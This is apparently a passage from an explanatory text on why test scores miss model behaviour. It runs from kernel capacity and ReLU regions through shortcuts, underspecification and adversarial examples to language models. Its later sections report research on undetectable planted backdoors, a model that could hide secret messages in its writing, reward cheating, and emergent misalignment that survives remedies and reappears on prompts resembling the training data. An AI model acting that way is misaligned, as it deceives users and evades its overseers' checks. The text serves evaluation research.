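The capacity of a family of models is the variety of labellings it can produce. One measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is n + 1 for linear threshold functions with n numerical features. Gaussian kernel classifiers have no such limit, because they can fit any labelling of any number of distinct points.

To see why, take n distinct inputs and give each one any label, +1 or −1. Put the similarity between every pair into an n × n matrix K, and let y be the list of labels. A classifier that stores all n inputs with weights β₁ to βₙ fits every label exactly if

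Kβ = y.

Hofmann and colleagues explain that the Gaussian kernel is strictly positive definite. This means that the kernel matrix K has an inverse whenever the inputs are distinct, so the weights β = K⁻¹y fit any labels y exactly. For example, the points −1 and +1 have a similarity of 0.018. Weights of −1.02 and 1.02 label the first point negative and the second positive, while weights of 0.98 and 0.98 label both positive.

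Four outputs were enough to identify the three-word spam filter because only one linear threshold function fitted them. Knowing that a model is a Gaussian kernel classifier rules out far less. Even if an observer has seen the model's outputs on all but one of a million possible inputs, some classifiers in the family that match those outputs label the last input positive and others label it negative. Someone who knows only the family therefore can't infer the model's output on any untested input, even from a perfect test score.

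*A representer theorem for deep neural networks* (2018) notes that kernel training has exactly one solution when the penalty for errors is convex. In that case, someone with the training data and settings could repeat the training and get the same function.

### What margin guarantees promise

A model that can fit any labels might be expected to memorise its training data and do badly on new cases. Support vector machines often do well anyway, and the usual explanation is the wide gap between the classes. An example's margin is its distance from the boundary, counted as negative if the example is on the wrong side. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, prove how the margin limits the error rate. If the inputs have length at most 1 and all n training examples have a margin of at least m, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

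error rate ≤ c × [ln(e·m²n) / (m²n) + ln(e/δ) / n],

where c is a fixed constant. A longer version of the formula allows some training examples to have smaller margins.

The number of features doesn't appear in the formula, so the bound doesn't get worse as features are added. Margins can therefore explain good results even with a kernel equivalent to infinitely many features. The bound depends on m²n, so a classifier with half the margin needs about four times as many training examples for the same guarantee.

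Larsen and Schalburg's formula matches a lower bound that Grønlund and colleagues published in 2020. For some distributions, the error rate can be that high, apart from the constant, so no guarantee based only on these quantities could be much stronger. With a margin of 0.1 and 100,000 examples, the expression in brackets is about 0.008, but Larsen and Schalburg don't give a value for c, so we can't convert this into an error rate. A hospital would learn more about a particular model by testing it on 10,000 new scans.

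The error rate in the formula is the probability of a wrong answer on a new case from the training distribution. Like test accuracy, it is an average over that distribution, so the two mirror-image classifiers could both have excellent guarantees and still disagree about every input beyond 2.52.

### How a shallow network can imitate almost anything

A Gaussian kernel classifier can also be drawn as a neural network with one hidden layer, in which each unit measures the similarity to one support vector. In most neural networks, training also determines what each unit responds to. A common type is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with one layer of m such units computes

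f(x) = c + v₁max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₘmax(0, wₘ·x + bₘ).

With 10 inputs and 20 units, this takes 241 numbers.

Several mathematicians proved versions of the universal approximation theorem in 1989. It states that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can come as close as we like to any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. With one input, it is easy to see how. The three-unit network

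max(0, x) − 2max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2)

is 0 below x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2 and stays there. Its graph is a triangle. By adding up many narrow triangles of different heights, we can trace any continuous curve as closely as we like.

The theorem doesn't establish how many units a task needs or whether training will find the right weights. The triangles also show how easily two networks can match on a test set and differ elsewhere. We can take any network with one input and add a tall, narrow triangle between two neighbouring test cases. The new network has three more units and gives different answers in the gap, but its output on every test case is the same.

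### Counting linear regions

A rectified unit is on for some inputs and off for others, and the border between the two is flat. If the network has two inputs, each unit's border is a straight line across a plane. These lines divide the plane into pieces called linear regions. Within each region, the same units are on, so the network's score is an ordinary weighted sum of the inputs. Three lines make seven regions if no two are parallel and all three don't meet at one point.

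Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, give the general formula. For m units in one hidden layer and n inputs, the number of regions is

C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,n).

A ReLU network with 10 inputs and one hidden layer of 20 units can divide its input space into at most 616,666 linear regions. If it has that many, a test set of 10,000 cases can reach at most about 1.6% of them.

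The number of regions in a shallow network doesn't depend on what the network has learned, so a large count isn't strong evidence that the network has far more behaviour than a test set could cover. If the borders are in general position, as they almost always are when the weights are random, a network with 20 units and 10 inputs has exactly 616,666 regions before any training. The regions also share the same 241 parameters. When an input crosses a border, one unit switches on or off and the other 19 contribute as before.

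Real inputs may also pass through only a few of the regions. Suppose the 10 features are so closely related that every realistic input lies on a flat surface with fewer dimensions. The same formula, with the number of dimensions in place of n, gives the most regions that the surface can cross:

| Dimensions of the surface | Regions crossed by 20 units |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21 |
| 2 | 211 |
| 3 | 1,351 |
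| 5 | 21,700 |
| 10 | 616,666 |

A test set of 10,000 examples could reach every region the inputs use if they vary in only two or three dimensions, but not if they vary in five. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) supports the more optimistic case close to the data. In networks with two and three hidden layers, small spheres around data points contained relatively few regions, and some contained only one.

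Hanin and Rolnick's main result is about networks with more layers, where the theoretical maximum number of regions is much higher. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025) restates a proof by Montúfar and colleagues that this number can grow exponentially with depth. In a network with two inputs and three layers of 32 units, the first layer can divide the plane into 529 regions, and each later layer can divide every existing region into at most 529 more, so the network can have at most about 148 million regions.

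Hanin and Rolnick trained networks of this size to memorise random labels for points in a plane, a task that should reward many regions. The networks started with about 4,600 regions, and training raised the number by only a small factor. A single layer of 96 units would have 4,657. Deep networks therefore have far fewer regions than their design allows, and about as many as shallow networks with the same number of units. Region counts thus give little reason to think that a deep network has many more behaviours than a shallow one of the same size, though the shallow network's count of 616,666 still stands.

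Linear regions are also a poor unit for describing a network's behaviour. In *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) trained networks with three layers of 1,024 units on the MNIST digits. They moved a short distance from each of 1,000 test images into the surrounding regions and compared the weights that separated the two leading classes. The weights usually pointed in similar directions, so neighbouring regions tended to behave alike. Zhang and Wu also cite earlier work in which this similarity falls quickly as networks get deeper.

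A network can also assign inputs in a single region to different classes. In one of Zhang and Wu's networks, the region around a test image contained inputs assigned to 8.8 of the ten digits on average. In another, trained with dropout (switching off random units during training), the average was 1.05. The networks' test accuracies were 98.0% and 98.2%, respectively.

### High confidence far from the data

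Some regions extend to infinity, which affects how a network classifies unfamiliar inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that if we keep multiplying almost any input by larger numbers, a ReLU network's confidence in one class approaches 100%.

The proof applies to both shallow and deep networks. There are finitely many regions and each is convex, so an input that keeps moving outwards in a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. In that region, each class's score is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the lead of the highest-scoring class grows in proportion to the distance. With two classes, a lead of s gives a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If the lead grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the confidence is about 99.3% after 10 units and 99.995% after 20. The proof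 requires only that no two classes have identical weights in that region.

Hein and colleagues also prove that a Gaussian kernel model without an offset becomes almost completely uncertain far from its stored examples. In the example with support vectors at −1 and +1, if we treat the two similarities as class scores and leave out the offset, every input more than 2.15 away from both support vectors gets a probability between 49% and 51% for each class. With the offset, the probability of "positive" settles at about 52% far from the support vectors. The classifier still answers "positive" to an input of −10, but anyone who sees the probability can tell that the answer is uncertain, which a ReLU network's probability might not show.

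Hein and colleagues tested the theorem on deep image classifiers. They multiplied images of random noise until a network assigned 99.9% confidence to one class. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a digit classifier and between 8 and 28 for three other networks. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to valid images. But when the researchers moved the multiplied images back into the valid range, the networks still assigned more than 95% confidence to one class for at least 98.7% of them.

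They also trained a network to give low-confidence predictions on noise. This network and an ordinary one both had an error rate of 8.87% on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. On noise, the ordinary network's average confidence was 82.5%, while the new network's was 10.0%, the lowest possible with ten classes. On photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, average confidence was 80.0% for the ordinary network and 32.7% for the new one. The two networks can't be told apart by their error rates alone.

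### Small changes near the data

Unfamiliar inputs can cause errors even when they are close to familiar ones. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, describe how to alter an input so that it evades a classifier, and discuss both support vector machines and neural networks. Their method uses the gradient, which gives the direction in which the classifier's score changes fastest. They recommend that designers use such attacks to compare models, because a model's ordinary performance doesn't show how well it resists manipulation.

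The formula for a kernel classifier does limit how quickly its answers can change. With a Gaussian kernel, the scores of two inputs x and x′ can differ by at most

‖f‖ × √(2 − 2K(x, x′)),

where ‖f‖ is a number that we can calculate from the support vectors and their weights. In the example with two support vectors, ‖f‖ is 1.40 and the score at −1 is −0.882. Every input within 0.47 of −1 must therefore get a negative score, whether or not anyone tests it.

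With many features, however, such a limit may protect only against tiny changes. If each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image changes by 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about four shades of grey, the image moves a distance of 0.48. That exceeds the 0.47 guaranteed in the example, though a person would hardly notice the difference. Deep networks are known for similar failures, but the problem also exists in simpler models.

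### Do these models lie between trees and deep networks?

Kernel methods and shallow networks are generally harder to read than simpler models. A small tree fits in a short table, while a Gaussian kernel classifier may need thousands of stored examples. The 241 parameters of a small network fit on a page, but the effect of each one depends on which units are active. A deep network may have millions of parameters. One exception is a support vector machine with a linear kernel, which is about as readable as Naive Bayes.

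A model's capacity depends more on the limits its developer sets than on whether that kind of model is considered simple. A Gaussian kernel classifier can fit any labelling of distinct points. So can a decision tree with no limit on its number of leaves, because it can give each point its own leaf. A neural network of fixed size can't fit every labelling, however deep it is.

The distinction between shallow and deep networks is also not sharp. Hanin and Rolnick found similar numbers of regions in both, and they cite work by Ba and Caruana in which shallow networks learned to imitate deep ones. Depth may make a function easier to learn without making it more complicated.

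Kernel methods and shallow networks differ most from each other on inputs far from the training data. As inputs move farther away, a Gaussian kernel classifier's score approaches its constant offset, while a ReLU network usually becomes more confident, whether it has one hidden layer or a hundred. A tree gives the same score throughout a leaf, however far the leaf extends. A tester may therefore learn more about how a model will treat very unfamiliar inputs from the type of unit it uses than from its number of layers.

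## What have deep networks been found to do that their test scores did not show?

Researchers looking for behaviour that test scores don't show have searched hardest in deep networks trained for one task, such as sorting photographs or reading X-rays. Some of what they found resembles the asthma rule, in that the network learned a pattern that holds in the data but doesn't help with the real task.

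### The tag on the horse pictures

Researchers often call a model's reliance on a shortcut the Clever Hans effect. Hans was a horse in the early 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his owner's unconscious cues.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a deep network, and the other was an older design that turns small image patches into a long list of numbers and passes the list to a linear support vector machine. On horses, the network's average precision, a summary of the precision-recall curve, was 81.6%, almost the same as the support vector machine's 80.5%.

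To see which pixels each classifier used, the researchers started from its score for "horse" and worked backwards. At each step, they divided a unit's share of the score among its inputs in proportion to what each had contributed. For example, if a unit's share is 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs get 1.5 and 0.5. The shares that reach the pixels add up to the original score and form a heatmap.

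The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. For some pictures, the support vector machine's heatmaps instead highlighted a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, in both the training and the test data. When the researchers erased the tag from a horse picture, the support vector machine no longer detected a horse, while the network was hardly affected. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the support vector machine detected a horse.

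In the most famous example of a shortcut, only the simpler model relied on it, not the deep network. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the deep network's earlier training on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection of photographs.

### Sorting the heatmaps

The deep network had a shortcut of its own, which the researchers missed when they looked through its heatmaps for all 20 classes. They found it with a procedure called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts a model's heatmaps into groups:

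1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20.
3. Link each heatmap to the few others that are most like it.
4. Look for groups with many links inside them and few links to the rest.

The last step estimates how many groups the heatmaps form. Let W be a matrix with a 1 for each linked pair of heatmaps and a 0 for every other pair, and let D be a diagonal matrix with each heatmap's number of links. The number of zero eigenvalues of D − W equals the number of completely separate groups. Real groups usually share a few links, so their eigenvalues are only close to zero, and the number of eigenvalues before a sudden jump to larger values suggests the number of groups. A person then looks at the pictures in each group to work out what they have in common.

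SpRAy found four groups among the support vector machine's horse pictures. One contained horses with riders, one contained hurdles and other riding equipment, and two contained tags, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. Among the network's aeroplane pictures, it found a group in which the heatmaps highlighted the borders. The network accepts only square images, so the developers had padded the others by repeating the pixels at the edge. Around aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue bands, which the network had learned to associate with aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. Yet aeroplanes were the network's second-best class, with an average precision of 88.1%.

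Test scores couldn't reveal either shortcut, because the test pictures had the same tags and borders as the training pictures. Suppose a test set has 100 horse pictures, 20 of them with a tag. One classifier recognises 80% of the horses whether or not there is a tag, so it finds 16 of the tagged horses and 64 of the others. Another finds all 20 tagged horses by their tags and 60 of the others. Both have a recall of 0.80, and if neither mistakes anything else for a horse, both have a precision of 1. A larger test set from the same source would not reliably separate them, because the second classifier could still use tags to make up for the untagged horses it misses. A few pictures of cars with tags would separate them, but nobody had a reason to include any. Researchers used the benchmark for almost a decade before anyone noticed the tags.

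A game score can be just as uninformative. A network that learned to play the Atari game Video Pinball scored higher than human players, but it never used the flippers, and its heatmaps did not highlight them. Instead, it repeatedly sent the ball over a scoring switch by nudging the table gently enough to avoid a penalty, though a real pinball machine would soon have ended the game.

### Shortcuts in medicine

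Since 2019, researchers have reported shortcuts in many other networks. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes two medical examples. Haynes and colleagues found that some networks for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays performed equally well when the lungs were hidden. Liu and colleagues identified which recordings in a standard collection came from people with Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy, using only the silent parts. The recordings of people with and without the disease probably differed in background noise or equipment.

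*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports that shortcuts are also widespread in networks trained without labels. Developers build many other models on top of these networks, so one shortcut could affect all of them.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five ways of correcting image classifiers that rely on shortcuts. They tested the methods under realistically difficult conditions, with little data and a shortcut cue that nearly always matched the label, even in the data used to choose between models. Methods that use explanations of the network's decisions generally worked better than the others. The most consistent one adds altered copies of the training images to break the link between the cue and the label.

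But four of the five methods need someone to mark which images contain the cue. SpRAy can mark them automatically, but it worked poorly when the cue was complex or when very few images broke the pattern. The shortage of such images also made it hard to tell which corrected network was best. If 99% of the images in a validation set of 200 follow the pattern, only two can be used to check whether a correction worked.

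### Networks that differ only by chance

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that networks trained in the same way, with nearly the same test scores, can fail in different ways. They call this underspecification, because the training data and the test score don't determine which of many differently behaving models training will produce. This differs from learning a shortcut, which we would expect a network retrained on the same data to do again if the shortcut is the best way to score well on that data.

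One of their examples is a model of an epidemic with only two parameters, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that people stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, cases grow at a rate of about β − 1/D. This rate is 0.3 a day if β is 0.5 and D is 5, and also if β is 0.4 and D is 10. Both versions fit the early data equally well, so we can't use that data to choose between them, even though the first predicts that at most 23% of the population will be infected at once and the second predicts 40%.

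A deep network has far too many parameters for this kind of analysis, so D'Amour and colleagues used experiments. They trained the same network several times, usually changing only the random seed, which determines chance elements such as the starting weights. They checked that the resulting networks had similar scores on ordinary test data, then gave them stress tests:

| Task | Networks | Ordinary test | Stress test |
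|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ResNet-50) | 50 | Accuracy 75.9%, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated images: 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Photographs (BiT, a larger network) | 30 | Accuracy 86.2%, standard deviation 0.1 points | Altered contrast: 46.2%, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| Similarity of sentences | 100 | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with the share of women in each job: 0.3 to 0.7 |
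| What a pronoun refers to | 100 | Accuracy 96.0% to 96.5% | Correlation with the share of women in each job: 0.26 to 0.51 |
| Eye disease | 10 | Similar AUC | AUC varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera |
| Skin conditions | 10 | Similar accuracy | Accuracy varied more within some skin types |
| Kidney injury | 15 | Normalised area under the precision-recall curve: 34.6 to 36.6 | Lower and more varied after changes to the times and selection of blood tests |

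The evidence is strongest for photographs. The ResNet-50 networks' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Other stress tests had smaller effects. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings, the standard deviation of accuracy was only about twice as large as on comparable ordinary photographs. But two ResNet-50 networks gave different answers to 51% of the ObjectNet pictures on average, compared with 16% of the ordinary ones. For the BiT networks, which were larger and more accurate, the figures were 25% and 6%.

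In the sentence test, the researchers looked for stereotypes about jobs by measuring how much more similar a network rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking". They did this for many jobs and compared the results with the percentage of US workers in each job who are women. Some networks' ratings followed these percentages closely and others' much less closely, although the networks were about equally good at the task. A network can therefore score well without strong stereotypes, and its score is little help in telling whether it has them.

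The kidney networks used the records of 703,782 patients to predict kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Staff usually take blood in the morning but also test patients they are worried about at other times, so the time of a test partly reflects what the staff already suspect. D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant. This changed many of the decisions made by two networks that differed only in their seed, and the changes in one network were mostly for different patients or different moments than the changes in the other. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without the times scored just as well on the ordinary test set, which suggests that they were unnecessary for the others too.

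The results for medical images are less certain because each task had only ten networks. For eye disease, the extra variation on the unfamiliar camera was more than the smaller number of images would explain (p = 0.007). For skin conditions, chance could explain the variation within every skin type tested except one, where the evidence against chance was modest (p = 0.03).

Linear models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from a person's genes. The models performed similarly on British people, who made up the training data, but their performance varied far more on people of other backgrounds.

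Averaging the outputs of several networks is a common remedy for such variation, but D'Amour warns that the average can do worse on a stress test than the best single network.

### Which network should diagnose the patient?

D'Amour and colleagues mostly compared average scores, but a patient cares more about whether another equally good network would have given a different diagnosis. To find out, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, 2025) trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image. For each combination of dataset and network design, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer.

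They then tested which networks were statistically distinguishable from the best of their 50, counting two networks as indistinguishable if the 95% confidence intervals for their error rates overlapped. In the main experiment of 1,000 networks, only two were distinguishable from the best.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because some of the test sets were small. The breast ultrasound set had only 156 images. The best network of one design got 9.6% of them wrong, and another would have needed an error rate of 21.8% to count as different. For blood cells, with 3,421 test images, the corresponding figures for the same design were 0.7% and 1.4%.

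Two networks can also differ in accuracy even when their intervals overlap. Suppose one network makes 50 errors on 1,000 images and another makes 70 on the same images. The intervals for their error rates are about 3.7% to 6.5% and 5.5% to 8.8%. McNemar's test uses only the images that exactly one network got right. Suppose the first network was right on 30 of these and the second on 10. If the networks were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 0.2% of the time.

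Lockfisch and colleagues found more differences when they applied McNemar's test. For one network design on abdominal scans, only 12% of the other networks were indistinguishable from the best on the test set. Some of these differences may be due to luck, since the best of 50 networks was probably lucky on that test set. But for every dataset and design, at least some other networks were indistinguishable from the best.

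The choice between such networks affected many diagnoses. The share of test images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. These figures overstate how often two networks disagree, because they include images on which only one network differed from the other 49. Two networks picked at random have a 96% chance of agreeing on an image if the 50 split 49 to 1, but only a 49% chance if they split 25 to 25.

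Complexity does not seem to be the main cause of these disagreements, since larger networks did not have noticeably more of them. Lockfisch and colleagues compared a network design with 5.3 million parameters to a related one with 19.5 million. On breast ultrasound, the larger design raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. On retinal scans, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 91.1% and the share by 9.9 points. On the other three datasets, neither accuracy nor agreement changed much.

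However, all 50 networks gave the same wrong diagnosis for some images, especially chest X-rays, so unanimous agreement does not prove that a diagnosis is correct.

### Changes too small to see

All the stress tests so far use inputs that look different to a person or carry different information. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues showed that an image classifier can also fail on a picture that looks unchanged. They started with a correctly classified picture and searched for the smallest pixel change that would produce a chosen wrong answer. With changes too small for a person to notice, they made a network classify a variety of pictures as ostriches. Many of these altered pictures, called adversarial examples, also caused errors in other networks, including some trained on different pictures.

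Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy later explained how tiny changes to many colour values can add up. Suppose an image has 150,528 colour values and the score is a weighted sum of them, with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. If we change every value by 1/255, a single shade, in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9. If we choose the directions at random, the changes mostly cancel out and the score typically moves by only about 0.015. Ordinary test images may contain random noise, but that noise almost never matches the pattern of the network's weights. A network can therefore have excellent test accuracy even if nearly every test image has an adversarial example close to it.

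The same arithmetic applies to a linear model, and earlier researchers had already used similar attacks on support vector machines. Deep networks made the problem famous because their ordinary accuracy was so high. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) still cites the collapse in accuracy on imperceptibly altered images as evidence that networks don't recognise objects as people do.

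The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate such examples during training and teach the network to classify them correctly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues used it to reach about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard set of attacks. The best networks classify nearly all the unaltered pictures correctly. The record may have risen since, but the researchers projected that larger networks and more data would bring accuracy under these attacks to about 90% at most, partly because some attacks change a picture so much that people misclassify it too.

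### Groups inside the average

Nobody has to alter an image to find behaviour that an overall score hides. Buolamwini and Gebru's study of face recognition, *Gender Shades* (2018), used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They asked three commercial systems to classify each person's gender:

| System | Error rate overall | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
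|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

In a 2019 follow-up, Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had released new versions that made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women, so the companies could evidently fix the problem once somebody had measured it. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, had error rates of 31% and 23% for this group.

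A tester might think to check results by skin type and gender. In medical imaging, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied groups that the labels don't record, a problem they call hidden stratification. One of their examples is a network that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, with an overall AUC of 0.87. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which is visible on the X-ray. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. The network therefore did worse on the patients who most needed it, since those with a drain already had a diagnosis. The dataset's labels didn't record drains, so someone had to go back and mark them in the images before calculating the two figures.

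### Would a better test set have caught these failures?

To a large extent, these cases show only that the test sets were poor. Pictures of cars with copyright tags, X-rays with the lungs hidden, or scans from a new type of camera would each have exposed a problem, and the resulting score would have been an ordinary metric. Researchers confirmed most of the failures by building such a test.

But the researchers had to know what to test for. Lapuschkin and colleagues tried moving the tag only after the heatmaps highlighted it, and they overlooked the aeroplane borders until SpRAy grouped the heatmaps. Passing one stress test also gives little assurance of passing another. D'Amour and colleagues gave 100 networks tests with spelling mistakes, negations and other difficulties, and the networks that did well on one kind of test often did no better than the others on the rest.

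Some weaknesses also differ from one network to the next. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a network with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed during training. Two large networks of this kind, with different random weights, have practically the same test error. Yet for each network, some small shift of the inputs roughly triples its error and barely affects the other's. A test set built around the first network's weakness will therefore not reveal the second's, which is equally serious but lies in another direction.

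Goldwasser and colleagues prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant behaviour in it that no efficient test of its inputs and outputs can find.

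## Why do language models and agents leave more unmeasured?

Most of the deep networks examined so far have a fixed list of possible outputs. An X-ray classifier outputs "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung", so anyone with labelled X-rays can fill in its confusion matrix. A language model generates text. If a user asks it to summarise a news article, thousands of summaries would be acceptable, and nobody could list them all in advance.

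### Marking open-ended answers

Testers can avoid this problem by setting multiple-choice questions or others with one correct answer, or by asking someone to mark each reply "good" or "bad". Either way they get an accuracy figure, but only for one task and one way of marking. A language model has no single confusion matrix, because the same model may also translate contracts and advise people about their divorces, and a correct reply can still be rude or far too long.

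A language model's score can depend greatly on how its replies are marked. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A model's reply contains its working as well as its answer, so the marking program needs a rule for picking out the answer. One model's accuracy was 23.2% under one rule and 56.6% under another, for the same replies. Singh tried this with only one model on one task, but the problem can't arise for a classifier that outputs only "positive" or "negative".

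Testers can also reward the wrong thing when they score text by comparing it with answers that people wrote. Holtzman and colleagues cite a study by Rohrbach and colleagues of programs that caption pictures. The programs sometimes mentioned objects that weren't in the picture, and those captions scored higher on standard metrics because their wording was closer to what people had written.

A language model can also show the same behaviour in many different tasks, whereas a spam filter has only one task. Holtzman and colleagues imagine a language model that can hide a secret message in whatever it writes. A tester might build a benchmark for messages hidden in poems, but the model could also hide them in computer code, so the tester would need to check every task the model performs. With 50 behaviours and 200 tasks, there would be 10,000 combinations to check.

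### How many prompts are there?

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts of exactly 20 tokens is

50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³,

or about 10⁹⁴. A test set of a million prompts would contain one in 10⁸⁸ of them.

This number greatly overstates the practical problem, because most of these prompts are gibberish that nobody would send. If only 10 of the 50,000 tokens made sense at each position, 10²⁰ prompts would remain, and many of those would reword the same request, which the model may answer similarly. Gibberish matters mainly if someone searches it for strings that make the model misbehave, as attackers do with tiny changes to images.

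It is much harder to choose 10,000 representative test inputs for a language model than for a digit classifier, because people keep finding new things to ask a language model for. The images that people want a digit classifier to read are all pictures of ten symbols, and 10,000 examples represent them fairly well. The number of possible inputs can't explain the difference, because there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images for a digit classifier, and a prompt would need about 400 tokens to have as many possibilities.

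### How people found out that GPT-2 could summarise

One of those new uses was summarizing articles with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. OpenAI had trained it to continue text from the web, where people often write "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") before a summary of a long post. If a user puts "TL;DR" after an article, GPT-2 tends to continue with a summary. It can also translate a French sentence into English if the user writes "French sentence:", the sentence, and then "English sentence:".

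Holtzman and colleagues find it hard to imagine how anyone could have discovered this from benchmark scores. Researchers could have fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on examples of a particular task) and scored it on that task, but the score wouldn't have shown what the original model does when given "TL;DR". They learned that by reading GPT-2's output.

GPT-2's weights were the same before and after the discovery, so the model was already capable of the behaviour. Someone who thought carefully about the training data might have predicted it, because the same pattern appears in web posts. Other behaviours have no such obvious source. For example, Holtzman and colleagues mention that many large translation models sometimes return an empty translation, which doesn't seem to come directly from anything in their training data.

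### Training on bad code, bad advice about everything else

Fine-tuning a language model for one task can also change how it behaves on others. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the best-known example, an experiment by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to write insecure code, which has flaws that an attacker could exploit. The resulting model also behaved harmfully in reply to prompts unrelated to code about 20% of the time. The rate was about 50% when they fine-tuned the newer GPT-4.1. They called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model is one that doesn't act as its developers intend.

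A test of the model's code, however large, would have shown only that the code was insecure, which the researchers already knew because they had trained the model to write it that way. But the harmful replies weren't rare, and with a rate of 20%, a tester who asked ten suitable questions on other subjects would have had an 89% chance of getting at least one.

Other researchers have since produced the same effect in several ways. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) lists experiments in which the training data contained bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. Emergent misalignment also appeared in models that learned to cheat on tasks to earn a higher reward in training, including under the conditions developers use for real products. In one experiment, the reward had no harmful content.

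*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports results for Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, before and after fine-tuning on risky financial data. The model's rate of misaligned replies rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The effect therefore doesn't depend on insecure code or on OpenAI's models, though the rates depend on which questions the testers ask.

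Different kinds of bad training data also seem to change a model's internal workings in nearly the same way. Soligo and colleagues, whose work the survey also describes, isolated this change in one model. Adding it to an ordinary chat model made up to 50% of the replies misaligned, and removing it from a misaligned model eliminated the misalignment. This makes it less likely that the harmful replies came from a quirk of one dataset.

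Emergent misalignment can be much harder to find if the developers have tried to get rid of it. *Knowingly Wrong* describes work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who tried three remedies:

- mixing the bad examples with harmless ones
- training the model on harmless data afterwards
- asking for the bad behaviour explicitly during training, so that the model would associate it with the request

After these treatments, the models looked normal on general tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training data. Suppose a tester asks such a model 3,000 general questions and gets no harmful replies. By the rule of three, the rate of harmful replies to such questions is probably below 0.1%, but this estimate doesn't apply to prompts that resemble the training data.

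A narrow model can't produce most of the behaviours that language model testers have to worry about. For example, a spam filter retrained on bad data may block the wrong messages, but it can't give dangerous medical advice.

### The same score with different answers

Even on a task that testers measure, a language model's behavior can change without its score changing. Developers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. They usually report that the compressed model is about as accurate as the original.

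Singh checked what such reports leave out, using published results that show which test items each model got right. The results covered 1,707 comparisons, each between an original model and a compressed version on one task. In 145 of them, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different items right.

The share of test items on which exactly one of the two models is right is called churn. If compression turns a share b of the answers from right to wrong and a share c from wrong to right, then

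- change in accuracy = c − b
- churn = b + c.

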